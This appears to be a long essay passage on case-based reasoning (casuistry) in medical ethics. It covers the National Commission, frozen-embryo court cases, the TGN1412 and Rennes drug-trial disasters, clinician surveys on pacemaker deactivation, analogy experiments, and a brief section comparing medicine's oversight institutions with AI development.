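Many of the Commission's recommendations became federal regulations, including the three conditions for research with children. In 1993 Gray surveyed former members and staff, and twelve replied. From their ratings, he counted four of the ten reports as successes, three as mixed and three as failures. The failures covered subjects on the edge of the Commission's remit, where its members had little expertise or interest. But "success" mostly meant influence. For example, half the respondents thought the report on prisoners had changed policy, but not all of them thought the change was good. None of this shows that the Commission gave the right answer about children, and Beauchamp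 doubts that anyone has resolved the underlying problem.

The second of the three conditions lets a researcher expose a child to a procedure only if the child already knows something like it, so the condition deals with novel procedures mainly by excluding them. Jonsen says the Commission had no answer for an urgent study that fell outside the conditions, such as research to stop a polio epidemic. People would have to wait until the situation arose and look at its actual risks and benefits. Postponing the hardest case was probably sensible, but it means the method's most celebrated success left that case undecided.

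A few years later the AIDS epidemic exposed an assumption that the settled cases shared. In Tuskegee, Brooklyn and the Nazi camps, researchers had imposed research on people who would have been better off without it. Beauchamp says the Commission therefore always treated taking part as a burden. But people dying of AIDS demanded places in drug trials, because a trial was the only way to get a treatment that might work. Jonsen told a later commission that he and his colleagues hadn't thought about epidemics: "We thought they had all gone away." Officials changed the drug approval process in response, but they learned of the mistake from patients and could not have found it by studying Tuskegee further.

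### Frozen embryos: children or property?

Mary Sue and Junior Davis, a Tennessee couple, tried for years to have a child by in vitro fertilisation. When they divorced, seven of their embryos were frozen at a clinic. She wanted to use them, and he didn't want to become a father. No American court had decided such a dispute between divorcing spouses, but there were two obvious comparisons in existing law.

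In 1989 the trial judge treated the embryos as children. He held that they were human beings and asked, as in a custody case, what would serve their interests. He gave them to Mary Sue so that she could have them implanted. The appeals court disagreed and gave the former spouses joint control. It cited *York v. Jones*, a federal case from Virginia in which a couple had sued a clinic that refused to send their frozen embryo to another clinic in California. The judge in that case had treated the clinic as the holder of the couple's property.

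In *Davis v. Davis* (1992), the Tennessee Supreme Court rejected comparisons of frozen embryos to both children and property. It placed embryos in "an interim category that entitles them to special respect" because of their potential for human life. This was sensible because neither comparison fit well. A child already has interests that a court can protect by choosing a home, whereas a frozen embryo may stay as it is for decades and becomes a child only if someone implants it. That potential also distinguishes an embryo from property such as furniture.

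But the judges couldn't decide the case from the new category alone, because "special respect" is compatible with implanting the embryos, giving them away or letting them perish. They decided it by comparing what each person stood to lose. By then Mary Sue had remarried and wanted to donate the embryos to another couple. Junior, whose parents had divorced and who had grown up partly in a home for boys, strongly opposed having a child who wouldn't live with both parents. The court ruled for him. It said that judges should follow any agreement the couple had made and, if there was none, weigh their interests. Under that test, the person who wants to avoid parenthood ordinarily wins if the other has a reasonable chance of becoming a parent some other way.

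Courts elsewhere have treated *Davis* as a starting point but reached different results. New York's highest court enforced a couple's signed agreement in 1998. Two years later, the highest court in Massachusetts refused to enforce one that would have made a man a father against his will. Iowa's supreme court decided in 2003 that nobody could use or destroy the embryos until both partners agreed. In 2012, a Pennsylvania appeals court awarded embryos to a woman whose cancer treatment had probably left her with no other way to have a biological child. The court properly distinguished *Davis* by weighing the same interests as the Tennessee court and reaching the opposite result because the facts differed.

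In 2024 the Alabama Supreme Court returned to the comparison with children. A hospital patient had wandered into a storage area and dropped some frozen embryos, and the parents sued under a nineteenth-century law on the wrongful death of a minor. Alabama's judges had already applied that law to fetuses in the womb, and they now found no exception in it for embryos outside the womb. Several clinics stopped offering fertility treatment because any accident might make them liable for a death. Within three weeks the legislature passed a law to protect them.

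Each step in Alabama was small, from a born child to a fetus and then from a fetus to an embryo outside the body. The ruling affected clinics because it applied to everyone who stores embryos, which is the difficulty Arras raised about deciding cases one at a time. Thirty-two years after *Davis*, American judges had plenty of precedents about embryos but still didn't agree on which older kind of case embryo disputes belonged with. Experience had clarified practical questions, such as who signed what and who can still have children, but hadn't settled what an embryo is.

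### TGN1412 in London

Judges can argue about embryos knowing the main facts, but the people who approve the first human trial of a drug have to rely partly on comparison to estimate facts that nobody has yet observed.

The German company TeGenero hoped its antibody TGN1412 would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. The antibody activated T cells, a type of immune cell, through a receptor called CD28. On 13 March 2006 eight healthy men took part in its first human trial, at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital, London. Six received 0.1 milligrams of the drug per kilogram of body weight, and two received a placebo.

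The researchers used monkeys as the settled case for judging the risk to humans. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram, five hundred times the men's dose, and the part of the receptor to which the antibody binds appeared to be the same in both species. The plan was cautious by the usual method of the time, which divided the highest dose that did animals no harm by a safety factor. Staff gave the men their infusions about ten minutes apart. Within roughly ninety minutes, all six who had received the drug were falling ill as their immune systems released large amounts of inflammatory signals. Their organs began to fail and they went into intensive care. All survived, but one lost his toes and parts of several fingers.

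Nobody had thought to check whether the same cells carried the receptor in both species, and the comparison failed on that point. The receptor, CD28, did match, but in 2010 Eastwood and colleagues reported that the class of memory T cells that mattered most carries it in humans and not in these monkeys.

A comparison with muromonab, an older antibody that also acts on T cells, would have been less reassuring. Doctors already knew it could set off a similar though usually milder reaction in transplant patients. The British government's expert inquiry, led by Gordon Duff, also heard from a doctor who had given one person a related combination of antibodies about ten years earlier. That person had become unwell, but nobody had published the result, so the people planning the trial had no way of finding the most useful precedent.

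Duff's group recommended that researchers testing risky new drugs instead work out, from the drug's action on human cells, the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect, and start there or below. Reasoning from mechanism in this way would have led to a very different first dose in London, where the inquiry estimated that the dose given occupied about nine-tenths of the men's CD28 receptors. The group also wanted researchers to dose one volunteer first and wait before dosing the next. European regulators adopted both ideas in a 2007 guideline.

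### BIA 10-2474 in Rennes

Ten years later a trial in France went wrong despite that guideline. The drug, BIA 10-2474 from the Portuguese company Bial, blocked an enzyme called FAAH, which breaks down some of the body's own cannabis-like chemicals. The precedents looked much better than tests on monkeys, because several other companies had already given people drugs that block the same enzyme. Those drugs had mostly disappointed as painkillers, but they had seemed safe. Bial's own drug had also been given to 84 volunteers without serious harm, in single doses of up to 100 milligrams or repeated daily doses of up to 20 milligrams.

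In January 2016 six more volunteers began taking 50 milligrams a day, and two others took a placebo. On the fifth day one of the six went to hospital. The next morning staff gave the other five their sixth dose. The man in hospital died within a week of admission. The other five also went to hospital, four with neurological symptoms, some of them serious, and the fifth for observation, although he had none. French inspectors later criticised the research company for continuing without finding out how the first man was, and for not telling the others about him before their next dose.

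An expert committee appointed by the French medicines agency suspected that the drug was acting on something besides FAAH, because the other FAAH drugs had caused nothing similar. In 2017 van Esbroeck and colleagues strengthened that suspicion when they tested the drug on human cells and found that it blocked several other enzymes involved in handling fats. One of Pfizer's FAAH drugs did not block those enzymes. The committee also noted that much lower doses already blocked nearly all the FAAH, so 50 milligrams could add new effects without adding to the intended one.

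The Rennes trial complicates the lesson of London. The people who relied on the earlier FAAH drugs were reasoning from mechanism, because they grouped the drugs by what they did in the body, but their knowledge, though correct, was incomplete. Waiting an hour or even a day between volunteers wouldn't have helped either, because the harm took five days to appear. When European regulators revised their guideline in 2017, they gave more attention to repeated doses, stopping rules, and whether a higher dose could still provide any new information.

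Both disasters were failures of factual prediction. The ethics committees that approved the trials were right about how much danger a healthy volunteer may face for a fee, but they wrongly believed that the danger in these trials was small. Given that belief, the approvals were reasonable. An analogy can therefore rest on entirely correct moral judgments and still lead people to approve something they would have rejected had they known the facts. Both failures were of the kind that is harder to catch, where the outcome depends on a feature that the settled case lacks.

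Lysdahl, Oortwijn and colleagues (2016), in *Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions*, reach a similar view of the method's limits. They compared six approaches to the ethics of health technology and rated casuistry "hardly applicable" where causes are uncertain or outcomes unpredictable, because nobody can know in advance whether the chosen analogy will cover the uncertainty that matters. They rated principlism just as poorly for uncertainty. Casuistry did better on conflicts between values. The ratings are informed opinion, based on the literature and the researchers' own experience, which includes developing some of the approaches.

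### Why these cases and not others

The London and Rennes trials are famous because they were disasters. Most first trials in humans end without serious harm, often after researchers have reasoned from animals or a similar drug in the same way, and nobody writes their history. Toulmin said in his interview that the many doctors who treat people well don't make headlines. The two disasters therefore show that a reassuring precedent can fail, and something about how, but not how often. To find that out, someone would have to collect all the first trials, record which comparison the researchers relied on in each, and count how often it failed.

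Hindsight adds to the distortion. Hofmann lists tendencies to overestimate the likelihood of events that come easily to mind and to see past events as more predictable than they were. He also cites evidence that people condemn the same behaviour more when it ends badly, even if by chance. Readers who already know about the monkeys' memory cells will therefore find it hard to judge fairly the people who acted without that knowledge.

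The published record favours successes, because a committee that fails to agree has little to publish. Such committees may be common. The best-known account of the National Commission comes from two people who went on to write a book in favour of casuistry. Fewer people have heard of the hospital committee that Ruth Macklin described in 1988 and Benjamin retells. Its members had to decide whether a pregnant Jehovah's Witness could refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life. Some compared her to any other adult Witness, who may refuse, while some physicians said that the fetus was a second patient. After two years and many changes of mind, the committee gave up, listed the competing principles, and left each decision to the patient and her doctor. Clinicians likewise still disagree about whether switching off a pacemaker resembles stopping a ventilator.

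A case history also can't show what would have happened under another method. Nobody gave the question about children to a second commission that reasoned only from principles. Such a commission might have reached the same three conditions, taken three years, or done better.

### What medicine had, and whether AI developers have it

Where reasoning from cases went well in these histories, four conditions helped. Similar cases recurred, so a court in Pennsylvania could use what one in Tennessee had learned. People could see what had happened to the patient or the volunteer. Somebody had the authority to stop a trial or change a rule. And the harm, though dreadful, was limited to six people or one family before others could react.

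In 2019 Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that AI development lacks much of what makes ethics work in medicine. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a duty of loyalty, while developers work for companies whose interests may conflict with users'. Medicine also has a long professional history from which to draw norms, and tested ways of turning principles into practice. Licensing boards, malpractice law and other mechanisms hold doctors to account, and AI developers had no equivalent to these.

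Mittelstadt criticised the habit of borrowing medicine's principles and wanted more ethical work to start from the actual problems of development. But most of his argument applies to cases too. A profession without a shared aim will find it harder to agree on what went wrong in a case. If nobody has a duty to report failures, people will have few settled cases to compare, as the unpublished antibody result shows. Without sanctions, a developer who has read the right precedent can still ignore it.

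The best reply is that medicine didn't start with these advantages either, at least in research, so AI's critics are comparing a young industry with what medicine became after its scandals. A doctor at the bedside serves the patient, but a researcher is trying to learn something that will benefit others. Jonsen recalls the physician Otto Guttentag saying that a clinician doing research should wear a red coat instead of a white one, so that patients could tell the difference. Beauchamp says that when the Commission began, many people thought researchers knew little about research ethics and that their subjects lacked adequate protection. Congress, regulators and hospitals then built much of what was missing, including a national system of review boards.

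Medicine's oversight institutions are also weaker than they first appear. When Jonsen spoke to a group of review board members in Portland, he found that many knew nothing about the Belmont Report. The national board that he and his colleagues had wanted for the hardest questions was defunct by 1998. Beauchamp complains that researchers mostly review other researchers. If reasoning from cases worked tolerably well under these conditions, it doesn't need everything on Mittelstadt's list.

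So his four gaps are real, but governments and companies could narrow most of them with licensing, independent review and a duty to publish failures. Developers could also adapt staggered dosing by releasing a system to a few users and waiting before releasing it to more. Whether that protects anyone depends on how long the harm takes to appear. It took ninety minutes in London and five days in Rennes, and a developer who doesn't know how long it would take with a new system can't tell how long to wait.

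## Do ethicists and doctors agree about the same case? Surveys and interviews

The members of the National Commission reached their conclusions together, so their agreement doesn't show what each would have said alone. Surveys are better evidence of individual judgment, because researchers can give many professionals the same description of a patient and collect their answers separately.

### One patient in seven versions

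In 1993 Ellen Fox and Carol Stocking published a survey of people who advise hospitals on ethical disputes. They surveyed 154 people at an annual meeting of the Society for Bioethics Consultation, with a response rate of 77 percent. Among respondents, 81 percent sat on an ethics committee and 62 percent worked as ethics consultants. Each read seven short case descriptions about a patient in a persistent vegetative state (sometimes awake but showing no awareness). The cases differed in what the patient had written in an advance directive (instructions for future treatment) and in what the family wanted.

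The respondents generally agreed about only one of the seven vignettes. In that one, the directive and the family both favoured stopping, and 93 percent recommended stopping all life-prolonging treatment. Answers to the other six varied considerably. No respondent followed the directive every time. The family's wishes, the use of scarce resources, the law, and what the respondents would want for themselves also influenced their recommendations.

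A vignette with 93 percent agreement is about as close to a settled case as a survey is likely to get. The other six vignettes described the same kind of patient, but changing the directive or the family's wishes was enough to lose the agreement. Very little of the certainty about the agreed case carried over to the others in the way Jonsen's billiard-ball analogy describes.

Fox and Stocking also compared the recommendations with published guidelines, but found most of the guidelines too equivocal to help. They could therefore report how far the respondents agreed, but not how many were right. Every survey of moral judgments has this problem, since a whole profession can agree on a mistake. Disagreement is a little more informative. When experts split evenly on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, half of them must be wrong, so a family who gets whichever consultant is on duty has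 an even chance of bad advice.

Fox and Stocking concluded that consultants needed clearer standards. Their follow-up study was *Ethics consultants' recommendations for life-prolonging treatment of patients in persistent vegetative state* (Fox, Daskal and Stocking, 2007).

### Agreeing on reasons, disagreeing on patients

Intensive-care staff in Canada disagreed even more widely. Cook, Guyatt and colleagues surveyed 1,361 doctors and nurses at 37 university hospitals for *Determinants in Canadian health care workers of the decision to withdraw* (1995). Response rates were between 74 and 89 percent. The staff rated how much each of 17 factors should count in a decision to withdraw life support. Each then chose a level of care for two of twelve imaginary patients, from five options ranging from comfort measures to full intensive care.

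The staff were fairly consistent about which factors mattered. The most important were the patient's chances of surviving the present illness and of surviving in the long run, mental function before the illness, and age. Yet more than half of the staff chose the same level of care for only one of the twelve patients. A majority is hard to reach with five options, so that figure makes the disagreement look worse than it was. The more worrying result is that for eight of the patients, more than a tenth of the staff chose opposite extremes of care. Their choices also varied with three things that are not facts about the patient: the city they worked in, the size of their unit and the years since they had graduated.

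Toulmin recalled commissioners who agreed about cases but couldn't agree why. Almost the reverse happened with the Canadian staff, who agreed on which features were relevant but disagreed about the patients.

Consultations in Japan fit Toulmin's recollection better. Nagao, Kadooka and Asai (2014), in *Comparison of ethical judgments exhibited by clients and ethics consultants in Japan*, examined all 60 requests that a free national advice service handled between 2006 and 2011. Doctors, nurses and sometimes relatives described a case on a form, and a team of typically three to five consultants wrote back. The form covered medical facts, preferences, quality of life and social utility, much like Jonsen's four topics. Clients and consultants therefore both started from something like a casuist's description of the case.

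In 35 cases, the researchers could compare the conclusions of the person who requested the consultation with those of the consultants. They agreed in 26, though for different reasons in 16 of those, and disagreed in nine. One disagreement concerned a patient in their eighties with severe lung disease, who had asked to be allowed to die during an earlier period off the ventilator but whose current wishes were unclear. The family opposed putting the patient back on the ventilator. The requester thought staff should do it if the patient's breathing failed again, while the consultants recommended comfort care.

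The researchers classed most of the other 25 cases as open, because the client's opinion was ambiguous or the consultants made no definite recommendation. The true rate of agreement could therefore be much higher or lower than 26 in 35. The consultants also settled their differences before replying, so the study doesn't show whether they would have agreed if asked separately. Nagao, Aulisio and colleagues (2008), in *Clinical Ethics Consultation*, separately questioned four experts about a patient with Alzheimer's disease, choosing one physician and one ethicist each from the United States and Japan. All four wanted to build a consensus, but their assessments and recommendations differed. With only two people from each country, the study can't show whether those differences were national or personal.

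*Bioethicists Today* (2024), a much larger survey of American bioethicists (824 respondents), finds that their general moral commitments predicted their opinions on particular issues. This is some evidence against Toulmin's view, though not strong evidence. The survey covered practices such as abortion and payment for organs, while Toulmin thought people agreed when they discussed individual cases in detail.

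### Is a pacemaker like a ventilator?

The best-studied dispute over an analogy in medicine concerns implanted devices that control the heartbeat. In the settled case, a patient on a ventilator understands that she will die without it and asks the staff to turn it off. Doctors and courts widely accept that the staff may do so. In the new cases, patients make the same request about a defibrillator or a pacemaker.

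A defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and gives a shock to correct it. In a dying patient, the shocks can be frequent and painful. A pacemaker sends small electrical pulses that keep the heart from beating too slowly, and the patient usually feels nothing. Some patients are pacemaker-dependent, meaning their own heartbeat is absent or far too slow without the pulses. If a doctor switches off the pacemaker, a slow natural rhythm normally takes over after a while, but the patient may die before it does, or may lose consciousness or develop heart failure.

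Doctors had little formal guidance on such requests before 2010, as Knight (2010) pointed out in *Can someone come turn off Mr. Smith's pacemaker?*. That year, Lampert, Hayes and colleagues published the *HRS Expert Consensus Statement on the Management of Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices* for the Heart Rhythm Society, an American professional body. They held that doctors may switch off either device at the patient's request, even if the patient isn't terminally ill.

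The argument has the same four steps as Anna's about the rifle. Staff may stop a ventilator because a competent patient refuses it and the underlying illness then causes the death. A patient who asks to have a pacemaker switched off is also refusing a treatment for an illness. Supporters still have to show that no further difference matters. They can point out that a ventilator also works continuously and does something the body can no longer do, and that a defibrillator is also inside the body. In Relias Media's *Experts*, the physician Paul Mueller, who has worked on several surveys of this dispute, applies the same considerations to heart devices as to ventilators and dialysis: "The treatment should not be the master of the patient."

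The philosopher Bryan Pilkington disagrees. He thinks doctors may usually switch off a defibrillator but usually may not switch off a pacemaker that the patient fully or largely depends on. He bases the distinction on intention, responsibility and replacement, and wants a leading cardiac society to change its policy.

Intention seems to separate the two devices because a doctor who switches off a defibrillator can aim to spare the patient painful shocks. A pacemaker causes no such pain, so it is harder to name a benefit of switching it off other than an earlier death. Responsibility also seems to separate them because a patient without a defibrillator lives until a dangerous rhythm occurs, perhaps weeks later, whereas a patient who depends on a pacemaker may die as soon as the doctor reprograms it. Both differences are real, but neither separates a pacemaker from a ventilator, since a patient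 may ask to come off a ventilator because she wants her life to end, and she may die within minutes.

The replacement objection is harder to answer because it starts from a different settled case. If a patient with a transplanted kidney asked a surgeon to remove it so that she could die, hardly anyone would call this refusing treatment. The kidney has become part of her. *Heartbeats, Burdens, and Biofixtures* (2021) argues that a pacemaker also becomes part of the patient, so that switching it off is closer to active euthanasia than to stopping a ventilator.

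| | Ventilator | Defibrillator | Pacemaker in a dependent patient | Transplanted kidney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the body | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Works continuously | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Needs a battery or mains power | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| How doctors stop it | Switch it off | Reprogram it | Reprogram it | Remove it by surgery |
| May they stop it on request? | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No |

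Supporters of deactivation reply that a pacemaker isn't a true replacement, but they define replacements differently. Three of them, quoted in *Heartbeats, Burdens, and Biofixtures*, say a replacement must be able to grow and repair itself and must need no outside energy or expertise. *Ethical and Legal Concerns Associated With Withdrawing Mechanical Circulatory Support*, which defends the right to stop heart pumps, counts heart valves made from animal tissue as true replacements. Those valves can't grow or repair themselves, so the two definitions conflict. It is also unclear why a battery should matter morally. *Ethical and Legal Concerns* makes a better point, that surgeons would have to injure the patient to remove a valve or a kidney, while a doctor can stop a pump without harming her in any other way. The same is true of a pacemaker.

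The case for treating the devices alike therefore seems stronger, but the comparison doesn't prove that they should be. Each feature of the pacemaker is also found in the ventilator or the defibrillator, where it raises no objection. But the pacemaker, like the kidney, both sits inside the body and works continuously, and neither of the other devices does both. Someone who thinks this combination matters can accept every other verdict in the table and still treat the pacemaker differently. The dispute illustrates the objection that Strong tried to answer, that a casuist's conclusion depends on the settled case he starts from.

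### How doctors classify the two devices

Kramer, Kesselheim and colleagues (2010), in *Ethical and legal views of physicians regarding deactivation*, surveyed 185 physicians at one American hospital. Nineteen percent said that switching off a pacemaker the patient depended on was physician-assisted suicide, and 9 percent called it euthanasia. For a defibrillator, the figures were 10 percent and 1 percent. Most of the physicians used neither label for either device.

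A larger survey the same year found something similar. O'Reilly (2010) reports in *Turning off heart devices near life's end stirs ethical, legal debates* that almost a third of the medical professionals who took part called withdrawing a pacemaker from a dependent patient assisted suicide or euthanasia, while very few said this about a defibrillator. Only 12 percent of the people who received the questionnaire returned it, and those with strong views may have been the most likely to do so.

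These labels are hard to interpret. Only 20 percent of Kramer's physicians correctly described the legal status of assisted suicide in the United States, so some may have used the term loosely. The label also doesn't settle whether the act is wrong. An online summary of the 2024 survey of bioethicists, *Survey*, reports that 59 percent thought it permissible for clinicians to help patients end their own lives, so two bioethicists could both call switching off a pacemaker assisted suicide and still give opposite advice.

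Familiarity may explain part of the difference. In Kramer's survey, 86 percent of the physicians had taken part in withdrawing a ventilator, but only 34 percent had taken part in switching off a pacemaker or defibrillator. Doctors also distinguish between older treatments. *Why Do Physicians Prefer to Withdraw Some Forms of Life Support* (Asch and Christakis, 1996) found that even after deciding to let a patient die, some doctors prefer to withdraw one form of life support rather than another, and linked these preferences to attributes of the treatments.

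Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because specialists who know the devices well also distinguish between them. For *Defibrillator Deactivation against a Patient's Wishes*, Verdino, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2015) invited 1,894 heart-rhythm practitioners from several continents to take an online survey, and 384 replied, mostly from North America. Of these, 93 percent did not consider it assisted suicide to switch off a defibrillator's shocks when the patient wanted this and had already refused resuscitation. But 83 percent thought this was ethically different from switching off pacing in a patient who depends on it.

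The same survey included a question about which other treatment each device resembles, and casuists should find this question especially useful. The most common answer for defibrillators, given by 43 percent of respondents, was that they are unlike any other intervention. Half the respondents compared pacemakers to dialysis, which keeps patients alive by doing the work of their kidneys. But patients may refuse dialysis, and doctors stop it when they do. At least 125 respondents must have both compared pacemakers to dialysis and considered pacemakers ethically different from defibrillators. They may have meant only that stopping a pacemaker is more serious than stopping a defibrillator, and still have been willing to do it.

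*Deactivating implanted cardiac devices in terminally ill patients* covers 787 people, who were members of the Heart Rhythm Society or representatives of device manufacturers. Of these, 78 percent had been involved in switching off a pacemaker for a terminally ill patient. Mueller now regards the matter as largely resolved.

### Three German patients

It was not resolved in Germany, where the law on pacemakers remained unclear. In 2022 Portig, Hofacker and colleagues (2024), in *Cardiologists' perspective on termination of pacemaker therapy*, sent questionnaires to all 288 hospital cardiology departments in the country. Nearly half the departments replied, returning 247 forms. In general terms, 84 percent of the cardiologists thought it possible and right to grant a patient's wish to have a pacemaker switched off. They then read about three pacemaker-dependent patients who had thought carefully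 about the request, understood the risks and had their families' support. The proportion who would switch off the pacemaker fell steeply:

- 61 percent for a dying man of 85 with hours or days to live;
- 28 percent for a woman of 60 with pancreatic cancer and about three months to live;
- 14 percent for a man of 75 with no serious illness apart from his heart condition, whose living will rejected life-prolonging devices from that age.

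All three patients competently refused treatment, so if that is the relevant similarity with the ventilator case, the cardiologists should have given roughly the same answer for each. They evidently gave a lot of weight to how soon the patient would die anyway. They might do the same with ventilators, but the questionnaire included no ventilator patients for comparison. The dying man's case also came first, and the order of cases can change people's judgments.

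Of the doctors who refused the dying man, about half said they would feel responsible if he died at once, about half feared legal consequences, and half worried about distressing symptoms. A court could remove the legal fear, and better records of what happens to such patients could confirm or remove the worry about symptoms, so neither concern needs a better analogy. In an earlier question about pacemakers in general, only one of 247 cardiologists objected that the device is an integral part of the patient's body. That objection, which philosophers find the most difficult, seems to have played little part in the doctors' decisions, unless some of them were expressing it when they spoke of responsibility.

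Cardiologists who had already switched off a pacemaker were more willing to do it for all three patients. They may have learned from experience that the act was acceptable, or perhaps only those who already found it acceptable had gained the experience. But eight cardiologists refused to do it for the 75-year-old man because they had seen a patient suffer after a similar decision.

### The stories doctors tell

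Researchers asked these respondents for a verdict or a label, and sometimes for reasons. They asked almost none of them to reason as a casuist would, by naming a settled case, listing how it resembles and differs from the new one, and judging how well it fits. The respondents' disagreement is therefore weak evidence of how often people who followed the method carefully would agree. It does show how much agreement casuists can start from, since their method relies on judgments that competent people already share.

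Jonsen and Toulmin also claimed that ordinary people already reason in roughly this way. Braunack-Mayer thought their evidence was weak, because the National Commission was a select group dealing with questions that most people never face. In 1993 she interviewed fifteen general practitioners in South Australia, all volunteers, and analysed the thirteen interviews with usable recordings. She asked each doctor to describe an ethical problem from work, then asked what they had done and why. She didn't ask for comparisons, but the doctors offered many. Besides the problems they began with, they told 84 stories, between two and fourteen per interview.

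In 49 of the stories the doctor stated a rule and illustrated it, and in 25 the moral point came from the outcome. One doctor, whom Braunack-Mayer calls Kingsford, believed in honesty but would never tell patients how long they had to live. He described a woman with lung cancer who had heard from a hospital that she had only a few months. Two and a half years later she was still alive, and very frightened. Another doctor, Silverman, described a friend whose doctor had sent him for a bowel test without mentioning that it might reveal cancer. The test found cancer, and the friend was furious that nobody had warned him.

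The doctors' reasoning resembles casuistry in its attention to detail, its maxims and its movement from case to case. But they made little use of clear settled cases, choosing instead stories they had lived through, 79 of 84 of which took place in a clinic or hospital. Kingsford's patient had an unusually slow cancer. A doctor whose patient had died in three months, before she could put her affairs in order, might have drawn the opposite lesson with equal confidence.

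The thirteen doctors' stories had received very little of the criticism that makes a case settled. Eight of the doctors said they sometimes asked colleagues for advice or discussed issues with them, and two said with regret that they never talked about ethical questions with colleagues. Thirteen volunteers can't represent a profession, though, and some of them may have known famous cases without thinking to mention them in an interview.

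## What experiments show about judging by analogy

The South Australian doctors reasoned from patients they happened to remember. Interviews can't show how much their advice depended on those patients, because we can't observe what Kingsford would have advised after seeing a different one. Experimenters can choose which case people read first, then compare their answers with those of people who read another case or none.

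### Noticing that an old case applies

Much of the laboratory work uses a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour and will die unless a doctor destroys it. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, while weak rays would harm neither.

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, had students read a military story before trying the puzzle. A general wants to capture a fortress where many roads meet. The roads are full of mines that a large force would set off but a small group would not, so he sends a small group down each road and they all arrive together. The doctor in the puzzle can likewise aim several weak rays at the tumour from different sides at once. Among 47 students who read the story and knew they should try to use it, 76 percent proposed all or part of this solution, compared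 with 8 percent of 50 students who had read no story.

The next experiment was closer to ordinary life, where nobody tells you which memory is useful. Students memorised three stories, including the general's, for what they thought was a test of recall, then attempted the tumour puzzle after a short break. When the instructions mentioned that one of the stories might help, 11 out of 12 students found the solution. Without that hint, only 3 out of 15 did, and Gick and Holyoak thought it likely that just one of the three had noticed the connection. Both groups remembered the general's story about equally well.

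These groups were tiny, but later work gave similar results. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, put the typical share of people solving the problem at about 75 percent with a hint, 30 percent without one, and 10 percent among those who had read no story. So perhaps one person in five (30 minus 10 percent) makes the connection unaided, though most people can use it once someone points it out.

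Holyoak and Koh also showed that people notice a connection much more readily when the two cases look alike. Their new puzzle concerned an expensive light bulb with a broken filament. A strong laser could mend the filament but would shatter the glass, and a weak one would do nothing. Of 21 psychology students who had read about the tumour puzzle in their textbook three to seven days earlier, 17 thought of aiming several weak lasers from different directions without being given a hint. Only one of 10 students whose textbooks didn't mention the tumour did so. A laser resembles an X-ray much more than an army does. In a second experiment, superficial resemblance affected whether people thought of the earlier case by themselves. Once they had been told to use it, the resemblances that bore on the solution mattered more.

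People who wait for the right settled case to come to mind may miss it, because they more readily remember cases that look like the new one. The most useful case may come from another field and look nothing like it. The hint's large effect suggests an easy remedy, which is to ask people directly whether anything they already know has the same structure, and to include people who know different things.

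### Comparing two cases

Strong wanted casuists to compare a new case with at least two settled ones, and experiments give this some support. In Gick and Holyoak's *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (1983), summarising a single story or being told its underlying principle didn't help students much. Students did better when they read two stories with the same solution and described how they were alike. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparing examples the best-established way to help people carry a structure over to a new problem.

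Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested how long the benefit lasts. The second story was about a fire chief who puts out a blaze by having a ring of people throw buckets of water on it simultaneously. In the first experiment, 47 percent of students who compared this story with the general's solved the tumour puzzle without a hint, compared with 16 percent of those who read and summarised both stories without comparing them.

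That advantage disappeared when students spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire before seeing the puzzle. Most of them still remembered the stories, since 71 percent of those who had compared them solved the puzzle in the end, once they had a hint. They apparently didn't connect the new task with the previous one.

Catrambone and Holyoak then added a third story, asked detailed questions about the goals, obstacles and methods in the stories, and reworded the puzzle to mention rays reaching the tumour "all at once". A week later, 74 percent of the students solved it without a hint.

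| What students did with the stories | Gap before the puzzle | Solved it without a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Summarised two stories | None | 16% |
| Compared two stories | None | 47% |
| Compared two stories | 30 minutes | 11% |
| Compared two stories | One week | 7% |
| Studied three examples with detailed questions; reworded puzzle | One week | 74% |

The last row comes from only 23 students, and this experiment can't show which of the changes helped most. An earlier experiment suggests that the changes work best together. Among students who had answered the vaguer questions, 10 percent solved the puzzle whether or not it was reworded. Among those who had answered the detailed questions and worked on a third problem, 18 percent solved the original version and 53 percent solved the reworded one.

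Comparing cases helps, but a quick look at two of them may not help for long. To benefit, a hospital committee or a group of regulators would have to ask specific questions about why each case was decided as it was, and return to them when a new case arrived. However, the experiments used examples with the same solution. Strong's two paradigms usually have opposite answers, like the Labrenz baby and the child whose cancer has returned, and the experiments didn't test pairs like that.

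### When the wrong case comes to mind

A good analogy can also stop people from looking further. In the 1980 experiment, students who had read no story offered an average of 2.12 solutions besides the convergent rays, while those who had read about the attack on the fortress offered 1.17. Of the students with no story, 28 percent suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2 percent of those who had read the story. The experimenters had told the readers to use the story, so the difference may partly reflect obedience, but a committee whose chairman opens with a precedent is in much the same position.

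A bad analogy can suggest a solution that doesn't work. Gick and Holyoak asked another 45 students to solve the general's problem before they saw the tumour puzzle. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road, 10 later suggested spreading the rays out over time. Only 3 of the other 21 did. This fails under the puzzle's rules because the rays still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. The students were free to write down ideas they didn't believe in, so some may have seen the flaw.

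The psychologist Thomas Gilovich published the best-known experiment on misleading cases in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). He gave students an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small democratic neighbour, and asked what the United States should do. In one version, refugees fled in railway boxcars and officials met in Winston Churchill Hall. In another, refugees fled in small boats and officials met in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during much of the Vietnam War. Students who read the version with reminders of the 1930s recommended a more forceful response, although details such as the building's name were irrelevant to whether force was justified. They didn't rate the crisis as more similar to the Second World War than the other students did, so the reminders seem to have influenced them without their noticing.

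Casuistry tells people to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones, but that helps only with features they know they are responding to. This weakens the objection casuists could make, that these results only show analogy done badly. Writing down the comparison and the reasons for it would at least show others what the advice is based on.

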